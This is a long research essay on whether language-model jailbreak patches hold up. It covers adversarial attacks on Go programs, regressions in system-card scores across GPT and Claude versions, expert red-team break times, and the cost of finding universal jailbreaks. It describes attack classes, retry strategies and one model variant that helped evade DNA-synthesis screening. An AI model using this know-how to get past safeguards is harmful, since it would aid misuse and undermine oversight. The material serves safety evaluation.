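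Restoring lost refusals can also be difficult, because models that give the same forbidden answers can need different repairs. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) tried the same repair on Qwen and Llama models that had lost their refusals in three different ways. The repair worked well for one group, partly for another and hardly at all for the third.

An engineer optimizing Chrome's V8 engine accidentally removed some of its Spectre defenses, which is roughly comparable to fine-tuning a model and losing some of its safety behavior. People could see the missing defenses in V8's compiled code, but they have to test a fine-tuned model to find out whether its protection is gone.

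### Go programs that lose to new versions of a known attack

People often disagree about what counts as harm in a jailbreak, or about whether the model could have understood a strange request. The board game Go avoids both problems because it has exact rules and a clear loser, and the best programs play far better than any human. If retraining on known attacks can remove a whole class of attacks anywhere, it should work in Go.

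*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, lost 97% of games to an opponent trained to beat it, even though amateurs could defeat that opponent. The opponent won mostly through cyclic attacks, which lead KataGo to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. An experienced human player learned to beat KataGo this way without a computer's help. Novices can easily learn the defense once someone explains it.

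From December 2022, KataGo's developer patched the program by starting a small share of its self-play training games from positions of this kind. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested that patch and two stronger measures in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

The patched program never lost to the original attacker. But when the researchers trained that attacker further against the patched program, it won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. The extra training took 8% as much computing as the defense. After the developer added more training positions, another retrained attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was searching about a thousand times more positions per move than it needs for superhuman play. The researchers also found a different attack, unrelated to rings, that beat an earlier patched version in 91% of games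 when that version searched less deeply.

Their second defense repeated the patching over nine rounds. In each round, they trained an attacker to beat the program, then retrained the program to beat that attacker. By the end, the program could beat the attackers from every earlier round, but it still lost 42% of games to the last one, even with a great deal of search. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the program, won 81% of games when the program used a moderate amount of search. The defense did give some protection, because that attacker won only 4% of games when the program searched eight times as much.

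Finally, they tested whether the weakness came from the type of neural network. They trained a strong Go program with a different design, the vision transformer, and a retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games, again with a cyclic attack. The researchers suspect the cause is that such programs learn by playing only against copies of themselves, which may leave some situations unexplored.

The programs seem to have learned a collection of particular shapes, where a person looking at these games sees one class of attack with one defense. Each patch worked against the attacks in its training data but carried over poorly to attacks that humans consider nearly identical. Williams-King and colleagues expected this pattern for jailbreaks, and in these games vague definitions can't explain it.

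Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work as a fix, if researchers can find the attacks with less computing. Defending against any fixed attack took little computing, but in the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

Go also differs from a chatbot in ways that could make attacks easier or harder. The attackers could query the program's network as often as they liked, while the program stayed frozen and nobody watched for suspicious play. A chatbot company can suspend accounts and update its defenses. But an attacker in Go has only a few hundred legal moves to choose from at a time, far fewer than the messages someone could send a chatbot.

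Nasr, Carlini and colleagues similarly reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that adaptive attacks defeated most of 12 published language-model defenses. Training an attacker and a defender together may still be worthwhile. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) did this with two language models, and the defender resisted three established adaptive attacks better than the alternatives did. Its advantage was greatest against attacks written in readable language, the kind it had trained on.

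### What the experiments leave out about deployed systems

Most of these studies used small open-weight models, because outsiders can rarely retrain companies' best models. The researchers also had to add their patches after the models' original training. Qi and colleagues would have preferred to build recovery examples into Llama's safety training from the start, but Meta had not published its training process. A developer can mix a patch into much more training data, which might make the patch broader or reduce its side effects, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

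A deployed product also contains more than a model. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of ten known attacks on systems that screened both the prompt and the answer. Nearly every attack was detected by at least one filter, so studies of models without filters have probably overstated how often these attacks would succeed in practice. Attacks that got past the filters tended to get worse answers. But the researchers chose attacks that had been state of the art against models, and most were not designed to beat these filters. Counting an attack as detected when any one filter catches it is also generous, since a product that ran all the filters would have every filter's false alarms.

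The attack success rate is a rough measure. For the past-tense attack on GPT-4o, it was 88%, 73% or 65%, depending on which of three automated judges scored the answers. The rate for OpenAI's o1-preview was 78% with GPT-4 as the judge, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that many of the model's answers were too general to help an attacker much. A patch can make answers less dangerous without changing the success rate, and these studies mostly count answers without measuring how much they would help an attacker.

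Finally, the patching experiments test one repair, or one batch of repairs, at a time, whereas real models accumulate them. Canesse and colleagues call this an open problem because small losses around each patch could add up, and one patch could disturb another. This does seem to happen in practice. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that one release more than halved a child-safety weakness, but other forbidden answers became far easier to elicit.

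## Jailbreak fixes and regressions across released model versions

Developers release new versions of their models every few months. Anyone can check whether a jailbreak patch has lasted by trying the same jailbreak on each version, and some patches have not.

In an early comparison of released versions, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 sensitive questions, asked first directly and then with AIM, a jailbreak shared online. With AIM, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 100% and then 96%. When the questions were asked directly, the share answered fell from 21% to 5% for GPT-4 and rose from 2% to 8% for GPT-3.5.

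Over three months, a well-known public jailbreak became much less effective on one OpenAI model but only slightly less effective on another. Neither model fully blocked even this one jailbreak, since the more resistant one still answered nearly a third of the questions.

In *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

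OpenAI has since replaced all of those models several times. Much of the record for later versions comes from the developers themselves.

### Scores in the developers' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic release their major models with system cards, which describe how the company tested the model and what safeguards it added. The table below compares versions only where the developer ran the same test on them. All six rows come from developers' tests of their own models.

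The first two rows come from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the third from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the fourth from a separate OpenAI post about Astra. The fifth comes from Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), which relays a statement from OpenAI's card. The last comes from Anthropic.

| Versions, oldest first | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant (October 2025), GPT-5.1 Instant, GPT-5.2 Instant | StrongReject, filtered | Safe replies: 85.0%, 97.6%, 87.8% |
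| GPT-5.1 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking | StrongReject, filtered | Safe replies: 95.9%, 97.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | New test: fixed set of machine-written attacks | Astra refused more often than the older models |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Separate set of cyber jailbreaks | Refusals: 59%, 91.5% |
| Earlier models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | OpenAI's jailbreak testing | Regression |
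| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic's misuse tests | Better overall, slightly worse in two areas |

OpenAI's version of StrongReject, originally an academic test, inserts a known jailbreak into a request for forbidden content, and an automated grader checks whether the reply breaks OpenAI's policy. Because so many models were passing, OpenAI kept only the examples that at least one of its models, from GPT-4o onward, did not consistently handle safely.

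GPT-5.1 Instant gave unsafe replies to 2.4% of these examples, and GPT-5.2 Instant to 12.2%. By these scores, the newer version lost more than three quarters of GPT-5.1's improvement over GPT-5. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the grader, but the rest appeared to be a real regression in some requests about illicit behavior. The company said it would look into this for future updates. The card does not explain what in the training caused the regression.

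GPT-5.2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, improved slightly on the same test. On difficult requests about illicit behavior with no jailbreak added, Thinking's score also rose, from 85.6% to 95.3%, while Instant's fell from 85.3% to 82.7%.

GPT-5.2 Instant scored 99.7% on a prompt injection test that hid malicious instructions in simulated emails, up from 57.5% for its predecessor. OpenAI cautions that it took the test from the same data it had used for training, so the score does not measure how well the model handles new attacks. GPT-5.2 Instant was also more vulnerable to jailbreaks that the previous version resisted.

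A change in training method does not always show up in these scores. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI moved from training models to refuse outright to training them on "safe completions", which can answer a sensitive question in general terms and leave out the dangerous details. OpenAI argued that refusal-focused training is brittle when users obscure their intent. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*, GPT-5's results on StrongReject were comparable with those of two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, and several groups of researchers reported jailbreaking it after its release. The older models were already passing most of the unfiltered test, so it left little room for improvement.

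### Five versions on one set of difficult requests

The longest series of scores on a single OpenAI test covers difficult requests rather than jailbreaks. OpenAI built the test from conversations in which its existing models had not responded well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the share of acceptable replies for five successive reasoning models, all tested without the classifiers and other safeguards used in products.

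| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behavior | 95.5% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Nonviolent illicit behavior | 99.0% | 99.3% | 100% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Hate | 80.8% | 92.7% | 94.3% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Self-harm | 92.6% | 96.1% | 98.7% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Gore | 80.0% | 87.7% | 83.1% | 80.0% | 70.8% |

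GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 in five of these six categories and better in the sixth, hate. OpenAI concludes that the GPT-5.6 models perform about as well as earlier ones except on gore. That category is narrow, covering gratuitously bloody content but not help with violence.

Small differences between these scores mean little because the test sets appear to be small. The gore scores are all consistent with a set of 65 requests, and the extremism scores with a set of 53. At those sizes, the drop in the gore score from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol would be six answers, and the drop in the extremism score from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would be four. Even allowing for this, it is hard to see a steady improvement across the five versions.

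OpenAI also compares versions on more typical conversations. It takes real ChatGPT conversations with the old model, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and counts violations. This method predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would break the rules about as often as GPT-5.5 overall, with forbidden sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and bad responses on mental health falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. Few other tests use real traffic to compare two versions on nearly identical inputs. But OpenAI samples the conversations at random, so presumably very few come from determined attackers.

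### New jailbreak tests in 2026

By July 2026, OpenAI was testing jailbreaks with attackers that can converse with the model and adapt to its responses. The company derived these attackers from its internal red-teaming, in which people or models attack a system to find its weaknesses. Results from this test and from StrongReject cannot be combined into a single series.

The scoring is also stricter. OpenAI reports the worst case for a given number of attempts, so a model attacked 100 times passes only if it resists every attempt. If the attempts were independent, a model that resisted each one 99% of the time would resist all 100 only about 37% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the same effect could give equally resistant models 97.5% on StrongReject and a much lower score on the new test.

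GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than earlier models on this test. OpenAI had not used these attackers in training, and says they were quite different from the ones it did use. The result is therefore better evidence of broad improvement than a score on known jailbreaks, though OpenAI built both the attackers and the model.

Astra's lead on the fixed set of attacks is harder to interpret. OpenAI had attacker models write those prompts to defeat past GPT models, and it acknowledges in the card that the older models were therefore bound to do badly. The prompts were not tuned against Astra in the same way. The patched Go program described earlier also looked secure until researchers retrained its attacker. OpenAI reduced the problem by taking half of the prompts from an attacker whose output it had kept out of training. This tests whether Astra can handle an unfamiliar attacker,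 but those prompts were still written to defeat its predecessors.

The largest gain with published numbers is on jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of them, while Astra failed to refuse 8.5%. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released at the highest level of its cyber capability scale, so the company had a strong reason to reduce these failures.

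### GPT-6.2 and a regression that an outside tester found

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. According to Mowshowitz, the GPT-6.2 Astra card reports that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". He considers the problem only partly mitigated. The adjustment probably made the models refuse a wider range of requests. If so, it compensates for the lost resistance without restoring it, and some legitimate users will probably get more refusals.

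SecureBio, an outside evaluator, found a related regression before the release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether a model will help evade DNA-synthesis companies' order screening. With the biological classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused every request, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. In some cases, the variant replaced the hazardous material with something harmless before helping. This reduced the direct risk, but SecureBio thought the help could still transfer to harmful uses.

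SecureBio received access on October 26 and sent its preliminary findings on October 30. On November 6, it received updated versions, and the one without classifiers again refused every request. In the variants with full production safeguards, the classifiers had blocked the requests throughout.

The model helped without anyone having to trick it, so this was not a jailbreak. But it shows how abruptly a trained refusal can disappear between versions, and that a developer can restore one within about a week. SecureBio describes the variants as sharing one underlying checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) with different safeguard configurations, so it is unclear whether OpenAI retrained the model or changed something around it. A perfect score on the same benchmark also doesn't show how far the repair extends to requests outside it.

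A user of the finished product would not have noticed this regression. SecureBio still considers the model's own refusals important, because an attacker might get past the classifiers, and some trusted customers can have the classifiers turned off.

### Mixed results at Anthropic

Anthropic's record is similarly uneven. The company reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6, with minor regressions in resisting harmful system instructions and prefill, the attack described earlier in which the attacker supplies the opening of a harmful answer. A model can evidently improve overall while becoming slightly weaker against an attack that researchers have understood for years.

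Sonnet 5 also refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in cybersecurity tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It refused more harmless requests as well, so some of that improvement may come from general caution.

Anthropic describes its standard safety test results as mixed when comparing Claude Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5, a more capable pair of models. It also says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. That is reassuring, but it depends on how hard people searched and how Anthropic rates severity, so it can't be used as a score to compare versions.

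Anthropic also changed the classifiers for Fable 5.1, giving them a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks. They still blocked fewer harmless uses than Fable 5's classifiers had at launch. When a jailbreak that worked on one version fails on the next, the reason may be the new classifiers, the new model or both.

### Different tests rank the same models differently

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report by the security vendor Cisco, shows that results depend heavily on the choice of test. Cisco sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 proprietary models from five developers. It also ran nearly 7,000 attacks in total across the models in conversations, where the attacker could adapt.

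Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate on single prompts, at 2.19%, but its rate in conversations was 11.16%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% on single prompts to 24.68% in conversations, and the rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate in conversations, at 7.89%. All three Amazon models were less vulnerable in conversations than to single prompts, one of them by almost 35 percentage points.

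The report does not track versions over time. Cisco sells AI security products, and it tested the models without the filters a real product would have. But if a developer had switched from one of these tests to the other between two releases, its models could have appeared to get safer or much less safe even if their safety had not changed.

Changing a model's settings can affect its resistance to jailbreaks as much as releasing a new version. When Cisco turned on reasoning for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the attack success rate in conversations dropped by 44.83 points, more than most new versions in this record changed a score.

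Conley and Chang also cite an analysis by Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on fixed sets of attacks correlate strongly with a model's general ability, while scores against attackers who adapt correlate with it much less. A rising score on an old set of jailbreaks may therefore partly reflect a more capable model and be a poor guide to how that model would handle a new attack.

### Old jailbreaks on new developers' models

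The broadest comparison by researchers outside the main companies is PandaGuard, by Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025). They ran 19 published attacks on 49 models, with and without added defenses, and compared the results with each model's release date. Safety did not consistently improve over time. Newer models varied more in safety than older ones, with GPT and Claude models generally doing better than open-weight models.

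Alibaba's Qwen3 models were in some cases less safe than its earlier Qwen2.5 models. Larger models tended to be safer than smaller ones of the same generation, so comparisons between generations depend partly on size. The researchers conclude that larger or newer models are not automatically safer, and that developers have to work on safety deliberately.

AIM, the jailbreak that Chen, Zaharia and Zou tried on ChatGPT in 2023, was still the second most effective of the 19 attacks, with an average success rate of 15% across the models. The past-tense attack from 2024 averaged 13%. The researchers called such fixed templates "surprisingly potent", given how long they had been public.

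The average combines very different rates for different developers' models. Across all the attacks, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave harmful answers less than 3% of the time without added defenses. The rate was above 20% for DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and for the very small Qwen3-1.7B. In the month of R1's release, the security vendor KELA reported that a jailbreak from the early days of ChatGPT worked on R1, though it no longer worked on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

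Patching a jailbreak in one company's model does not protect another company's, because the patch consists only of changes to the first model's weights or a classifier in front of it. Similarly, RISC-V chips came to market without many of the Spectre mitigations that Intel and AMD machines already had.

New developers can include old jailbreaks in their safety training because those jailbreaks are public. The low attack success rates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 suggest that a developer can block most of them. DeepSeek-R1's results are therefore better evidence of how much work DeepSeek put into safety than of whether jailbreaks can be patched. Defenses added outside the model also helped, typically reducing attack success by a third to a half.

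PandaGuard's low rates don't measure how these models would fare against a determined attacker. GPT-4o did far worse in the past-tense study described earlier, which allowed many tries at each request. PandaGuard averaged over many attacks, some weak, and counted only answers that its judge gave the highest possible harm score. It also used a fairly small model, Llama-3.1 8B, to write attacks, and found that judges disagreed enough to affect the results.

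### Why the processor record is easier to read

A patch to the Linux kernel changes its source code. The change stays there until somebody removes it, and anyone can look it up. After KAISER became part of Linux, developers did not have to add it again for each later version.

A developer cannot copy a learned refusal into a newly trained model in the same way. It can reuse the training examples, but the new model has to learn from them alongside the rest of its training data, and may generalize from them differently. This is probably why refusals sometimes disappear even though nobody intended to remove them. A jailbreak can start working again because the developer released a new model, whereas attacks on patched processors mostly required a researcher to find a new method.

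Developers now test for regressions. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing on GPT-6 Astra to make sure they still failed. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI says it uses tests based on representative prompts mainly to check for regressions. Software engineers rerun tests for bugs they have already fixed for the same reason. Such tests can only detect a loss of protection against the attacks they include.

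It can also be hard to tell which version somebody tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, describes two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use at the same time. ChatGPT users got the August version, while the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July one. A report that a jailbreak no longer worked on "GPT-5.6 Sol" could refer to either. "GPT-5 Instant" in the first table also refers to a particular version, the one from October 3, about two months after GPT-5's release.

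The published scores of older models also change between OpenAI's system cards. The December 2025 and July 2026 cards both give results for GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking in the same categories.

| Model | Category | December 2025 card | July 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Gore, earlier called violence | 93.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Gore, earlier called violence | 95.3% | 87.7% |
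| GPT-5.1 Thinking | Self-harm, with images | 93.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Self-harm, with images | 94.1% | 98.6% |

OpenAI says it only renamed the violence category, without changing the underlying test, but GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 13 points lower in the later card. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that it takes comparison scores from recent versions of older models. Any of these could be responsible. For self-harm with images, the difference is probably due to the grader. In December, OpenAI checked the failures by hand, found that the grader had wrongly marked some replies as unsafe, and promised to correct it.

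GPT-5.6 Sol's gore score in the July card is 24.5 points lower than GPT-5.2's in the December card. Within the July card alone, the drop is 16.9 points. Comparisons within one card are more reliable, since the developer has usually scored all the models the same way, but they rarely go back more than a few versions.

OpenAI also removed the easiest examples from StrongReject, and by the time of GPT-6 Astra it had retired two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models scored close to the maximum. A test that every model passes can't distinguish between them, but removing it ends the public record of whether the old attacks still fail. OpenAI may continue that record internally through the regression tests.

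Developers correct system cards after publication. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on June 9 and had a list of corrections, most of them minor, by June 11. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, then added Astra's results on the new versions. Running an older model on the new tests is a simple way to keep results comparable.

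A model's jailbreak scores can also be misleading about the product built on it, because the product can become harder to misuse even as the model becomes easier to jailbreak. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's 2026 cards leave out its classifiers, which the company says make jailbreaks much more difficult. OpenAI also reports that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models.

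Researchers can still run a 2018 exploit on a 2018 processor, but they usually lose access to a company's old models when it retires them. Open-weight models are an exception. Anyone with copies of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 can test both with the same attacks and grader, so outsiders can check that regression more easily than most of the others.

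## How much effort expert testers need to break deployed safeguards

A working jailbreak shows that a model can be broken, whether it took ten minutes or a month to find. But a patch that raises the time from ten minutes to a month is still very useful, because most people looking for forbidden help will give up long before then. It therefore makes sense to measure effort separately from whether a jailbreak exists. OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests, probably exist for any model, and it wants finding them to take considerable time and effort. Anthropic's draft severity scale scores how easily an attacker could obtain a jailbreak separately from how much the jailbreak would help.

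Of the four outcomes of a patch, even a very large rise in effort shows only that a class of attacks has become harder.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that attacks leading models in cooperation with the companies that make them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by December 2025 its testers had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tried. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

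The time expert testers needed to break the safeguards varied widely. The first row of the table comes from UK AISI's report. The other two come from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of AISI's red team (Davies, 2025).

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse, two models released six months apart | 10 minutes (older model) | Over 7 hours (newer model) |
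| One model, two kinds of request | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

UK AISI describes the first row as a roughly 40-fold increase. The increase applies only to biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and to one pair of models that the institute does not name. It may not extend to other requests to the same model, as the second row shows. Some developers add monitoring for a single kind of misuse, which leaves the safeguards against other kinds about as easy to break as before.

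The two times in the first row also measure different work. The 10 minutes for the older model cover an expert finding and applying an attack that was already public, not the time spent inventing it. The 7 hours for the newer model include inventing a new attack. If that attack became public before the developer blocked it, the next person might need only minutes. Part of the 40-fold increase may be simply because the newer model's developer had blocked the public attacks.

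Other factors make the increase look smaller than it was. Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says the red team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. With its older methods, the team might have needed longer than 7 hours. UK AISI also expects a novice to take far longer than its experts.

The testers sometimes have help that no outsider would get. For work on its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed, unreleased prototypes, internal policy guidance, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some mitigations and enforcement so the testers could examine one part of the system at a time. An outsider would have to get past every layer at once and could lose their account while trying.

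UK AISI attributes the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards more than to better models. In a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. Open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone with a copy can remove, have improved much less.

### Newer results on cyberattacks

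UK AISI does not seem to have published a newer estimate of how long experts need to break safeguards against biological misuse. It announced none in the safeguards posts it had listed by late November 2026, though in a February post it introduced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert work will become a less useful measure if software does more of the search for jailbreaks.

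The 2026 results are mostly about cyberattacks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that the red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent.

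UK AISI then tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards after each one. OpenAI reports that the testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some of these worked throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, apparently without making the model less capable. The testers could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording, and how the classifiers labeled each message. OpenAI worked to block each reported jailbreak before the release, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

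By comparison, specialists spend months reverse engineering to find a new Spectre bypass. The comparison is rough because UK AISI had inside help, while Spectre researchers usually have to work out an undocumented design themselves. Still, jailbreaks appear to take much less effort to find, even on some of the best-defended models.

### Four models and the same 1,500 attacks

FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit in California, estimates in dollars the effort needed to break a model's safeguards. For its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), it ran the same attacks on four leading models in June and July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

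The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities, and built software that can combine them in more than 100 million ways. The software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. All the attacks were fixed in advance, so none adapted to a model's replies.

The full test has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if it gets usable harmful answers to at least 75% of a domain's requests (54 of 72). To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then on 24, and dropped any that succeeded on fewer than half. An attack with a true success rate of 75% would pass the first screen about 97% of the time, so that screen probably eliminated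 few effective attacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if one exists |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models, Grok and Gemini. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the figures were about 2% and 46%. The expert had not tailored the attacks to either model, and mostly exploited the same weak areas as the random search, but more effectively.

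The average costs of $58 and $278 are the money spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate for an attacker who screens attacks cheaply, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred requests, and stops at the first that works. This estimate adjusts for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one trick provide less information than ten different tricks. Excluding biology, the estimated cost is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain.

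Both methods rank the models in the same order, but they rank the domains differently. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards at $24, well below its average for Grok as a whole. In the more careful estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok's safeguards broke. All these costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would pay.

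Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, although the announcement says $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain. The biology result may overstate the safeguards' strength, because the automated grader missed a third of the successful biological jailbreaks that people identified in a validation sample. If it missed answers evenly at that rate, an attack that always worked would score about 67% and fail to qualify as universal. The misses can't be that even, because ten expert-guided attacks qualified as universal for biology on Grok 4.3, the previous version.

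None of those expert-guided attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. This matches UK AISI's finding that a developer can strengthen safeguards in one domain and leave others exposed. Earlier versions of the two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in this test.

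### Known attacks and a minimum standard

FAR.AI concluded that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defense. The test was almost certain to find known classes of attack, since most of its techniques came from public sources. The finding that defenses exist is more informative. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same 1,500 attacks, so at least two companies have safeguards that stop them, and other developers could build similar ones. Timm and colleagues attribute this resistance to more than a year of work on several layers of defense, including filters, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and probes of its internal activity. Their tests do not show which layer stopped which attack.

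The researchers adapted most public techniques instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts in circulation. If they were right, the results for Grok and Gemini show how vulnerable a model can remain after its developer blocks known prompts. The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that a developer can block many new versions of a known technique. That is better than blocking one prompt at a time, though it doesn't remove the cause of the vulnerability.

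FAR.AI turned this into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model must not reliably give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks in response to any known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks. A model that fails lacks protection that competitors already have, but a model that passes may still be insecure, partly because the first version of the standard leaves out adaptive attacks, which take more resources to run. That omission is serious for the strongest models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* found that most of the attacks that still worked on those two models were adaptive.

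### Bug bounties

Bug bounties pay outsiders for flaws they find, which brings in testers from beyond government institutes and testing companies. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that an external bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but that UK AISI had made progress toward one during a brief initial test. Hours of testing by different groups are evidently not equivalent. Anthropic has since opened a bounty program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

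OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for a single prompt that, in a new chat, would get GPT-5 to answer all ten of the bounty's biological and chemical safety questions. OpenAI (2026) turned its later GPT-5.5 bounty into a permanent private program in July 2026 and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. The increase doesn't show whether anyone had won the smaller reward.

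An unclaimed bounty is fairly weak evidence of security. A tester who estimates a one-in-ten chance of winning $50,000 can expect an average of $5,000, perhaps for weeks of work, and will most likely earn nothing. Skilled people may therefore work on something else. The rules for reporting a flaw and discussing it publicly also affect who takes part.

### A thousand attempts at one in a thousand

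Attackers can make up for a low success rate by trying many times. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If attempts are independent, a safeguard that stops 99.9% of them would have about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts (1 − 0.999^1,000). After 3,000 attempts, the chance would be about 95%.

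This calculation roughly describes a program attacking a processor. Trujillo and Yan caused wrong predictions on one Intel chip in only 0.037% of attempts, but if the attempts were independent, 10,000 of them would have about a 98% chance of causing at least one. The processor doesn't watch for repeated attempts, but a chatbot company can. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds and may restrict or ban them.

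Bans can change the result considerably. Suppose that on each attempt the attacker has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of losing the account, and otherwise tries again. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01)

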